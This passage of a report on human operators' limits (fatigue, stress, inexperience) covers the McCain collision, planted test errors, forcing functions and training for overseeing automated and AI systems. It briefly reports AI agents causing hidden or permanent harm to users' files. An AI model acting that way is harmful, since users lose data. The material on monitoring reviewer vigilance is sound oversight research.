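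Pupil size changed with fatigue in all five tasks. Pupils shrank by 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres in one task that imitates a pilot's several jobs. Workload affected the bodily measures in only two tasks, and Kelley and colleagues concluded that performance was the most reliable marker of both fatigue and workload. The pilots' own sleepiness ratings rose at least as clearly as their reaction times in the psychomotor vigilance task. Asking pilots how sleepy they are may therefore work fairly well during a single sleepless night.

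The time of day could mislead a fatigue detector that relies on heart rate. In the multitasking test, the pilots' heart rate fell by about seven beats a minute between roughly 13 and 21 hours awake, but was higher again at 27 hours. The test at 21 hours took place at around 5 a.m., so the body clock probably explains the dip. A detector that treated a slow heart rate as a sign of fatigue would have rated the pilots as less tired later that morning, after six more hours without sleep. Earlier research found that a heavy workload widens the pupils while fatigue narrows them, so a tired pilot's pupils might look normal in an emergency. Kelley and colleagues did not find that workload effect, possibly because fatigue or bright screens masked it.

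The experiment also included a memory test in which fatigue lowered the pilots' sensitivity (d') but had no detectable effect on their response criterion (c). If fatigue affects operators the same way, urging a tired operator to speak up sooner would not restore her sensitivity.

Kelley and colleagues note that nobody has fully examined how specific these measures are, and they did not build a fatigue detector. A measure that responds to fatigue may also respond to heat, worry or a bright window. High accuracy in a laboratory does not solve this problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research that estimated people's mental load from several bodily measures with better than 90% accuracy. Suppose a fatigue detector correctly classified 90% of impaired operators and 90% of fit ones, and that operators were dangerously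 impaired at 5% of checks. In 1,000 checks, it would catch 45 of the 50 impaired operators and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 fit ones. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, and supervisors would soon learn to ignore them. Its overall accuracy would also be lower than that of a detector that never raised an alarm, which would be right 95% of the time.

Many operators would object even to an accurate sensor. A device that records an operator's heart activity throughout a shift can reveal illness or heavy drinking, and a manager could use the record to decide whom to dismiss. Operators who expect this will look for ways to defeat the sensor, making its readings less useful for safety. The European Union's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals classify fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does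 not cover fatigue detectors for pilots and drivers.

### Judging the load from the surroundings

Conklin and colleagues consider body sensors too invasive and fragile for a submarine and propose estimating the crew's load from data the vessel already records. Their example is a technician who runs the weapons control system and would also review an AI system's warnings about intruders on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Simple rules would rate the load as high when, for instance, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour.

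The AI system would then handle more of the unimportant warnings itself and log them for later inspection. It would send the technician only the riskiest ones, perhaps with a single step of its reasoning to check. Whenever the submarine's outside communications made an attack more likely, the system would pass on more warnings, even if the crew was busy. It could also send a doubtful case to experts on shore, but only when the submarine could communicate.

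Conklin and colleagues have not tested any of this with operators. They call their central claim, that such data predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result."

The rules depend on how busy the room is, so they would treat a beginner and an expert alike, or a rested technician and a sleepless one. They could also add work at the wrong time. A quiet passage in deep water would count as low load, so the technician would get more to review just when a tired person is likely to drift off. In the army experiment, the researchers saw pilots nodding off in the last simulator session. When the workload was low, pilots held their airspeed worse in that session than in an earlier one, but when it was high, they held it better. The flights were not identical, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference, but it would be risky to assume that a tired operator with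 little to do has attention to spare.

### Review times, overrides and planted errors

An employer can also use software to record how long an operator spends on each request and how often she overrules the machine. Conklin and colleagues note that the length of an AI system's written reasoning predicts how long people take to review it, which gives a rough standard for comparison. A programmer who approves a long change in two seconds cannot have read it, but taking 10 minutes doesn't prove that she read it closely, since she may have been away from her desk.

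Changes over time are more informative than averages, but they are still ambiguous. An operator whose reviews get faster over several months may have become skilled or complacent. If her reviews get faster during every shift and slow down again after each break, fatigue is more likely. Override rates also depend on how often the machine errs. If it errs in 2% of cases by day and 6% at night, a perfect reviewer will overrule it three times as often at night.

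An employer can remove this ambiguity by planting known errors in the work, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts. Airports already do this with software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. For an AI agent, the software would occasionally insert a dangerous request and block it if the operator approved it. The employer can calculate both d' and c from the share of these planted requests she approves and the share of harmless requests she refuses. By varying the timing and type of the errors, the employer can begin to tell the limits apart.

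| Pattern of missed test errors | Likely explanation | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| She misses more late in the shift or at night | Fatigue or loss of attention | Repeat the same kinds of error after sleep or a break |
| She misses one kind of error at any hour | A gap in knowledge | Ask her to explain such a case without time pressure |
| She misses many kinds at any hour, and colleagues in the same conditions do not | A trait, weak motivation or broad inexperience | Test whether she can find the errors when she has a strong reason to try |
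| Nearly everyone misses the same errors | Bad design, poor training or shared fatigue | Change the display, or test a rested crew |

The method needs more planted errors than one might expect. An operator who catches 16 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. If her rate fell from 80% at the start of her shifts to 60% at the end, the employer would need about 80 planted errors in each period to have a good chance of noticing. Learning how a shift pattern affects a whole team is therefore easier than diagnosing one person. Judging an individual by a few misses would repeat the mistake of early researchers on accident proneness.

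Planted errors also change how closely operators pay attention. If one request in 1,000 is really dangerous and the employer adds 10 false ones, the operator sees 11 that look dangerous instead of one, and will probably watch for them more closely. This is good for safety, but the test then overstates how well she would do without planted errors. She may also learn to recognise them, or dismiss a real error as another test. Secret tests can feel like traps, and operators may accept them more readily if the employer announces the practice and does not punish people for single misses. In a related proposal, Conklin and colleagues would require technicians to review a sample of cases at regular intervals, so that they don't approve everything once the AI system handles most of the work.

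### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48. Investigators found that the people on the bridge were tired, poorly trained and poorly supervised.

Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the ship's new touch-screen system for steering and speed because it had given so many false alarms. That night he ordered the crew to use a backup mode, which gave him more direct control but removed a safeguard. In this mode a station could take over the steering alone, whereas in the normal mode sailors at both stations had to confirm the transfer.

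At about 5:20 a.m. Sanchez noticed that his inexperienced helmsman was struggling with both steering and speed, and told him to pass the speed control to a sailor at the next station. Steering was also transferred to that station during the handover. Each screen showed which station had control, but in small green text that neither man noticed. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no effect and called out that he had lost steering.

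The handover had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, so the right one turned the ship to the left. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The evidence of fatigue is strong. According to Professional Mariner, the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the sailor controlling the speed said he had not slept that night. Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea* adds that the collision happened during the body clock's low period, from about 2 a.m. to 6 a.m.

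The training was poor too. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times, and the petty officer responsible for teaching the crew to use the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself. A large red button would have returned the steering to the helmsman, but the crew thought it sent control to the stern, and nobody pressed it. The bridge team also did not supervise how the second sailor carried out his orders, so they did not notice that the propellers no longer matched.

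The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing the button, according to the findings in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. Even a tired crew might have pressed it if they had understood it, and a rested crew with the same false belief about it might still have left it alone, so knowledge seems to have mattered more than sleep at that moment. But a rested sailor might have spotted the green text or the uneven propellers. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB listed fatigue among its findings but not in the probable cause.

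Nobody can say what percentage of the accident came from fatigue. If a collision requires several failures, preventing any one of them would have prevented it, so their shares of the cause need not add up to 100%. The squares in the noise formula do add up, but they describe averages over many judgments and could not show how a sleepless night affects a sailor using an unfamiliar control in heavy traffic.

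A remedy for one limit can also make another worse. Sanchez's navigator and second in command had advised him to put extra sailors on watch for the approach. He declined because he wanted them to get another hour of sleep. He had heard that the crew of another destroyer had been overworked before a fatal collision two months earlier. His concern about fatigue was reasonable, but his decision left fewer people on the bridge to notice the mistake.

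### When "operator error" hides bad design

The investigators agreed that the sailors had made mistakes and that the steering had not malfunctioned. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that human error had been compounded by "complacency, indifference, non-compliance, overconfidence and disregard for watchstanding requirements." Most of these are complaints about character. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely.

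Psychologists have raised this objection since the 1940s. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones (1947) analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error" in the use of aircraft controls. In about half, the pilot had confused one control with another, for instance by raising the landing gear instead of the wing flaps. On many aircraft these controls looked alike and sat close together, and their positions varied between aircraft types. Both experienced pilots and beginners made such errors, which suggests that neither inexperience nor bad character fully explains them. Fitts and Jones argued that better-designed controls could prevent many of the accidents blamed on pilots.

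They collected stories of errors but did not count how often pilots used the same controls correctly, so they could not calculate how much each design raised the risk. Still, a manager who treated every error as carelessness would have kept replacing pilots and left the confusing levers in place.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, so organisations may prefer to blame the operator. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

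The McCain case partly fits. The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and he and the petty officer in charge of training pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Miller and colleagues found that nobody responsible for developing or introducing the navigation system had faced any known consequences. According to ProPublica's *Navy Commander Tainted Investigation*, the head of the Navy said that everything in both of that summer's collisions had been within the control of the captains and crews. Yet the sailors had not chosen the screens, and the ship's manual was three years out of date.

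However, Sanchez did control some things. He chose the backup mode and decided against the extra sailors. The Navy also disciplined several admirals, so the blame extended beyond the ship's crew. Elish's argument is about who gets blamed, and an operator who gets too much blame can still have made a poor decision.

It can also be too easy to blame the design, because in hindsight a better control would seem to have prevented almost any mistake. The McCain's system had been in use on other destroyers for years without a major accident, which suggests that the design alone was not enough to cause one. The design could still have been unsafe, because other crews may have made the same errors in open water, where they had time to recover. A fairer test would put other trained crews through the same handover in a simulator, without telling them what to expect. If many of them lost track of the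 steering, replacing the original sailors would do little to prevent another accident.

USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that the Navy planned to put physical throttles on all the destroyers with this system, starting in the summer of 2020. A sailor can feel a lever's position without looking at a screen, which should help tired and inexperienced people most, but it does not make them less tired. Government auditors later found that more than 60% of officers slept five hours or less during a deployment (The Washington Times, 2021).

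## Delay and rest

Delaying a decision may help a frightened or exhausted operator, but only if the operator's judgment recovers faster than the situation deteriorates. A stressed operator often recovers just by waiting, but a sleepy one needs sleep. Waiting half an hour won't make a beginner much more experienced or a careless person much more careful.

### When waiting pays

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose an alarm has frightened a controller, and her chance of a wrong decision is p₀ if she decides at once. As she calms down, it falls towards a lower limit, p₁. If T is the number of minutes she takes to get 63% of the way there, her chance of error after t minutes is

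p(t) = p₁ + (p₀ − p₁) e^(−t/T)

If a wrong decision costs C and each minute of delay costs h, waiting t minutes has an expected cost of C·p(t) + h·t. She should wait for as long as another minute saves more in expected errors than it costs in delay. The saving shrinks as she recovers, and the best time to decide is

t* = T ln[(p₀ − p₁)C / (hT)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number.

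Suppose her chance of error would fall from 30% towards 10%, a wrong decision costs 100, and T is 20 minutes. If each minute of delay costs 0.25, she should wait about 28 minutes. Her chance of error is then 15%, and the expected total cost has fallen from 30 to about 22. Waiting longer, until she was completely calm, would add more cost from delay than it saved by preventing errors. Each of the other rows of the table changes one assumption.

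| Situation | What changes | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened controller, slow fault | Nothing | 28 minutes |
| Faster fault | Each minute costs 1 | None |
| Mistake that she can easily undo | A wrong decision costs 10 | None |
| Inexperienced controller | T is 1,000 working hours | None |
| Careless controller | Her chance of error stays at 30% | None |

Waiting can still help when the operator's limit is inexperience or character, if it gives someone else time to arrive. Suppose a colleague with a 10% chance of error is 10 minutes away. Even if each minute of delay adds 1 unit of loss, waiting for her adds 10 units and reduces the expected loss from error by 20.

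The model assumes that recovery starts at once and that every minute of delay does the same harm, but neither is certain. Working memory may get worse for a while after stress begins, as Shields and colleagues found, so a short wait could be worse than none. A leak may do no harm for 20 minutes and then ruin a pump.

A sleepy operator can become more likely to make an error as she waits. *Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks* (Wilson, Russell and Caldwell, 2006) reports a study in which nine young adults stayed awake for a night and were tested five times. In one task, they supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft and chose targets on radar images. Performance got worse in the last one or two sessions, though how much depended on the task. An operator who puts off a difficult decision from midnight to dawn will probably make it in a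 worse state.

### Designs that give operators time

Engineers can design a plant so that its operators have time to think. Automatic systems should keep a nuclear plant safe for about 30 minutes before anyone needs to act, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors. The 30 minutes start when operators in the control room learn that a safety system is needed. They can use the time to find the cause and plan a response.

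Operators may act sooner, for instance by starting a safety system early or restoring one that has failed. But the design should stop them from switching off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling water within minutes because they had misunderstood the state of the reactor.

If a crew would need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault and 10 to deal with it, the rule requires the designer to assume that they start acting at minute 30 and finish at minute 40, rather than at minute 30. She must show that the plant can last that long without them. If the diagnosis takes 45 minutes, they finish at minute 55.

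ONR's reason is much the same as the one in the waiting model. Operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation, and the risk falls as they have time to think. But the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs, such as a crane driver's, where the right response is always to stop the crane. It also warns that time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one. A crew that misunderstands the plant could spend the whole 30 minutes planning the wrong response.

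A car can give its driver more time by stopping. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to signal the driver to take over when the system can no longer cope. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a standstill, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the signal. A startled driver can take longer than that to recover. The automatic stop protects them if they do nothing, but not if they grab the wheel after five seconds and steer the wrong way. A stationary car can also be a hazard on a motorway, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

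Software can hold an AI agent's actions until somebody is ready to judge them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also saves earlier versions as the agent works, so the agent can see what each command did and reverse it.

They tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful side effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it and interrupted the user less.

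In the waiting model, holding the changes makes delay less disruptive, because the agent can carry on while the user puts off her decision. She could review the work the next morning, after a night's sleep. But she may then face hundreds of changes at once and skim them, so the system doesn't necessarily solve approval fatigue.

An undo button also can't reverse everything, since nobody can take back a password once an agent has leaked it. Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, some of the loss was permanent. The true share may be lower, because people probably don't report damage they can repair in a minute. In about one in 10 of the cases where the reports showed when the user discovered the harm, the user discovered it only some time later, so an undo button that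 works for an hour would not have helped all of those users.

### Naps in the cockpit

Operators usually have to sleep before an emergency begins. The best-known test of this idea is *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues, 1994), a NASA study of 21 pilots in three-person crews on Boeing 747 flights across the Pacific. Twelve pilots could take turns sleeping in their seats for 40 minutes during the quiet part of the flight, while the other nine kept working.

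The pilots in the rest group slept on 93% of their opportunities, for 26 minutes on average. During the flights they had 81 lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task, or about seven each, while the smaller group without naps had 124, or about 14 each. Over roughly the last 90 minutes, including the descent and landing, recordings of brain waves and eye movements showed 34 brief signs of sleepiness in the rest group and 120 in the group without naps.

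The nap made no difference to how alert the pilots said they felt. Four of the nine pilots who were supposed to keep working fell asleep, which is further evidence that people can't always tell how sleepy they are, or do much about it.

The two-process model gives a rough idea of how long a nap's benefit might last. An operator who has been awake for 22 hours has a sleep pressure of about 0.73. By the equations given earlier, a 26-minute nap would lower it to 0.66, and it would return to 0.73 after about four hours. That is long enough to land an aircraft, but the nap does not make up for lost nights. By the ninth day of their schedule, most of the pilots had lost sleep, and the naps did not noticeably reduce the average debt of about nine hours.

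Rosekind and colleagues gave each pilot 20 minutes after a nap to recover from grogginess before returning to duty, and they ended the rest periods an hour before the descent. Two researchers sat in the cockpit, which may have changed how the crews behaved. The study covered only one pattern of flights, and with a crew of three, two pilots were always awake.

On a two-pilot flight, a nap leaves one person in charge. Hilditch, Arsintescu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the causes and consequences of controlled rest on the flight deck*, followed 31 pilots on 120 two-pilot flights for a European airline that allows naps. The pilots decided whether to nap, and napped on 70% of the flights. At the start of the descent, those who had napped responded faster than those who had not, by about 11 milliseconds if we convert the average speeds into times, but they had no fewer lapses and felt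 no less sleepy.

The benefit looks much smaller than in the NASA study, but comparing pilots who napped with those who did not may understate it. Pilots who felt sleepier before take-off were more likely to nap, so the nappers might have done worse than the others if they had not napped. The researchers adjusted for reaction speed before the flight, recent sleep and night flying, but could not remove every difference between the groups.

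Banning naps does not keep pilots awake. Hilditch and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 7,000 European pilots in which 76% said they had briefly and unintentionally fallen asleep in flight during the previous month. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US Federal Aviation Administration has allowed naps when enough extra crew are aboard to keep two pilots on the flight deck, but has not authorised them in the cockpit seat.

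### Breaks and limits on working hours

Operators who monitor screens may also need short breaks from the task. Under European Union security rules, airport screeners look at a continuous stream of X-ray images for no more than about 20 minutes, then do something else for at least 10. This schedule requires three screeners for every two machines. Breaks make most sense for uninterrupted watching like this. The Swedish helpline nurses, who were talking to callers, rated cases much the same before and after their breaks. A 10-minute break also does little for someone who has slept only four hours.

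Regulators try to protect sleep by limiting working hours. In early 2025, Part 117 of the US aviation regulations limited a two-pilot passenger crew to between nine and 14 hours of work at a stretch, depending on the number of flights and the starting time. The limit was nine hours for crews who started soon after midnight and up to 14 for those who started in the morning, so the rule took account of the body clock as well as the time awake. It also gave pilots 10 hours off before duty, including the chance of eight hours' uninterrupted sleep. Cargo airlines did not have to follow the rule, although they do much of their flying at night.

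American nuclear plants had simpler limits. As of early 2025, Part 26 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations allowed an operator to work up to 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. The limits were the same by day and by night, so they did not account for the body clock. They may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

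Time off doesn't guarantee that an operator will sleep. A controller who spends the night looking after a sick child may arrive at work exhausted without having broken any limit on working hours. In Part 117, the FAA tried to address this problem by requiring pilots to declare that they were fit to fly, but people who have slept badly for weeks are poor judges of their own fitness.

### Pausing before accepting advice

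Even a rested operator may accept a machine's advice too quickly. Designers can try to prevent this with a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people stop and think before they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. Some people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to ask for its advice, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

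The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so they could replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Right answers overall | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
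| Advice with forced thinking | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced thinking made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and the 30-second wait did not differ significantly from the other two methods. But when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. So people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, though they got somewhat better at telling the two apart.

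To benefit from a pause, people also need some relevant knowledge. People without AI could find the right ingredient about half the time, so the participants had some knowledge to draw on while they waited. But a programmer who doesn't understand a command may learn nothing by looking at it for another 30 seconds.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high reduced this over-reliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little. The participants learned the right answer after every question, and operators seldom get such feedback. The researchers also could not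 predict trust accurately from people's behaviour, so software that used this method would have to keep asking users to rate their trust.

The kind of thinking people do may matter more than the delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. People who answered questions about the plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered what would happen if a step changed, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. In another experiment, *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to follow good advice more and bad advice less, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

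*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias caused by AI advice among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods did especially little for people who dislike effortful thinking. People may also use extra time to convince themselves that the machine is right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often.

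Users often dislike the methods that help them. In the meal experiment, people who liked a system better tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the questions about assumptions led to fewer mistakes. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes one who copied the AI's output word for word and rejected any obstacle to doing so. If an employer lets people turn off the pauses, the users who need them most may do so.

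The dislike is partly reasonable, because pauses take a lot of time. Suppose a 30-second pause cuts the share of dangerous commands that a programmer approves from 64% to 48%, the same drop it produced in how often people accepted wrong advice about meals. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, preventing one bad approval takes 6,250 pauses, or about 52 hours of waiting. If the software pauses only for a group of commands in which one in 20 is dangerous, preventing one bad approval takes 125 pauses, or about an hour.

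## Training

Training is the obvious remedy for inexperience. It can also change what people do when they are frightened, tired or careless by nature, though it does not remove those conditions. How much it helps depends on what people practise. Few researchers have retested trainees months later, so it is often unclear how long the benefit lasts.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Operators of a reliable machine see few failures at work, but a trainer can stage some in a simulator. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried this with 24 people who used an automated aid to run a simulated process. The researchers warned all the trainees that the aid might fail, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did.

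However, they looked at the system no more often than the others while the aid was reporting no fault. They had learned that the aid could name the wrong cause, but they still relied on it to raise the alarm. The training therefore seems to have done nothing to prevent omission errors, in which an operator misses a fault because the machine did not flag it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite kind of practice on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. Everyone again received the warning. For half the students, the diagnostic aid also failed to detect two of the 10 faults during training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. In that time it missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

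| Error | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little. But after the students who had received only the warning encountered one missed fault, they did almost as well as those who had already had that experience in training, when mistakes had no consequences. The training made no difference to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice.

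Trainers have to stage each kind of failure separately. A programmer who has practised refusing dangerous commands that an AI agent submits for approval may still overlook one that the agent runs without asking.

Practice with the right kind of failure seems to reduce automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which may be true if preventing it means eliminating it. In an experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), an aid gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of a session. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it give one at the start followed the wrong advice, compared with nine of the other 44. Chance could still explain the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.05).

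The early failure also made students check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Those who had seen it kept this up for two hours, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

More checking does not help if people stop paying attention to what they check. In another experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who made the error spent no longer on each reading than usual, while those who caught it slowed down. A trainer who only counted the readings each student opened would have passed all 11. Trainers would learn more by asking trainees what each reading shows and whether it fits the diagnosis.

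### Feedback and work without automation

People also need to learn whether their judgments were right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first session of 200 questions, and it carried over only modestly to other kinds of judgment. One round of feedback might therefore help a programmer who is too sure of her approvals, if it covers commands like those she approves at work.

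An employer can provide this feedback by planting errors in the work and telling the programmer whether she caught each one. Beginners also need to know why their answer was right or wrong. A controller who learns only that she blamed the wrong pump can't tell which reading should have changed her mind.

Operators who may have to take over must also practise doing the job by hand. The amount of practice they need seems to depend on how much the machine normally does. In the Berlin experiment with the 18 errors, students whose aid diagnosed faults improved at diagnosing them unaided about as much as students who had no aid. Their control of the system by hand improved too, unless the aid had also carried out the response for them. The experiment lasted only hours, so it can't show how much manual work preserves a skill for years.

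In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The study of Boeing 747 pilots by Casner and colleagues suggests that this advice targets the wrong skill, because the pilots' hand flying had declined less than their navigation and diagnosis. An airline could instead switch off the flight management computer in the simulator and make the pilots work out where they are. It would also have to vary the simulated faults, so that pilots don't learn to recognise only a few.

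### Preparing for surprise and stress

In training sessions, airline pilots often know which emergency is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on events such as a stall and an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded well when the events came as they did in training, but less consistently, and often less appropriately, when they came unexpectedly. They had learned the responses but relied partly on cues from the training session to know when to use them.

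In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of training pilots to handle control problems in a simulated aircraft of a largely unfamiliar type. One group of 10 practised in an unpredictable and varied way, while a comparison group practised predictably. The training took half an hour of flying, according to *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment.

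In a later surprise test, the pilots whose training had been unpredictable made better use of the throttle and airspeed (PsyPost, 2018). Landman and colleagues concluded that such training carries over better to unexpected situations in flight, which is a somewhat stronger claim than a simulator test with small groups can support. The experiment also changed two things at once, so it is unclear whether the pilots benefited from not knowing what would come next or from meeting a wider range of problems. This distinction matters more to researchers than to trainers, because an airline can easily provide both.

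Unpredictable practice mainly helps people reinterpret a situation, while other courses try to reduce the stress itself. For *Startle Effect Management* (2018), Field, Boland and colleagues worked with the airline KLM to develop a simple technique for startled or surprised crews and a training session to teach it. Other researchers have taught airline pilots a four-step routine in which they calm down by taking a deep breath and relaxing their shoulders and hands, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, and then make a plan and carry it out.

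The routine gives a startled pilot something useful to do while she recovers. It also makes her check the basic readings before she settles on an explanation. But it takes time, and she must have the aircraft under control before she starts. The routine might not have helped the West Caribbean captain, who already had an explanation and was ignoring the evidence against it.

Psychologists have spent longer testing a more general method, stress-exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects people, then practise skills for coping with it, and finally use those skills while a trainer gradually adds stress. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of a closely related method, stress inoculation training, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between training and performance under stress. If the two groups were the same size, this would mean that the average trained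 person did better than about 74% of untrained people. The effect on anxiety was larger, so people may feel much calmer after a course but perform only somewhat better.

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits of training under one source of stress carried over to a different source of stress and to a new task. This is encouraging for operators, because no trainer can reproduce the fear of a real accident. However, the study used simple laboratory tasks, and noise or time pressure is easier to cope with than the thought that people may die.

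### Learning about sleep and learning while short of it

Nobody has found a way to train people to be immune to sleep loss. Van Dongen and colleagues found that people who cope badly with one sleepless night tend to cope badly with the next, so experience does not seem to protect them. Operators can still learn to sleep before a night shift, plan naps, and avoid making difficult decisions in the hours before dawn. They can also learn to report how long they have slept rather than how alert they feel, because that feeling is a poor guide after weeks of short nights.

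Barger, Runyon and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 studies of fatigue training for shift workers and found that it generally improved sleep and safety, although the evidence was of low quality. A course can't help much if the roster leaves too little time for sleep, or if operators lose pay when they report fatigue.

Trainees need sleep too. In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero et al., 2018), eight people steered two small satellites around a laboratory floor while avoiding simulated space debris. Each person did this in two sessions, one after three nights with nine hours in bed and the other after three nights with about four. The order varied between people.

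In the second session, people who had first done the task rested and were now short of sleep lasted an average of 56 seconds before a collision or the end of the trial. Those who had done the sessions in the reverse order lasted 43 seconds, even though they were now rested. The first group also moved the satellites over an area about twice as large. This used more fuel but helped them avoid collisions, which they had been told mattered more than saving fuel. Schneider and colleagues think that people who learn while rested understand the task better and develop better strategies.

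The experiment had only eight participants, so one or two naturally skilled operators in the first group could have produced much of this difference. The task was also so hard that only 12 trials ended without a collision. Nobody was rested for both sessions or short of sleep for both, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sleep on learning from its effect on performance. Schneider and colleagues call for a larger study. But letting trainees sleep costs little, and an employer who runs simulator sessions at the end of a night shift may be wasting some of the money spent on them.

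### Courses that try to change conduct

Because personality changes little, employers have mostly tried to change how people of any temperament behave. Airlines do this through crew resource management, which they introduced around 1980 after several accidents in which crews communicated badly. The courses teach captains to ask for other people's views and first officers to press a warning until someone responds. Even a timid first officer can learn a standard phrase for challenging her captain.

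Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of these courses. Crews generally liked them, learned from them and worked together better, at least in simulators. The review could not establish whether the courses prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most evaluations to detect a change.

The effects of training can also fade. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) reported that crews' support for its basic ideas declined over the years, even with refresher courses, and that a small number of pilots rejected the training from the start. Those pilots may be the ones whose conduct most needed to change, in which case an average improvement across an airline would be weak evidence that they had improved.

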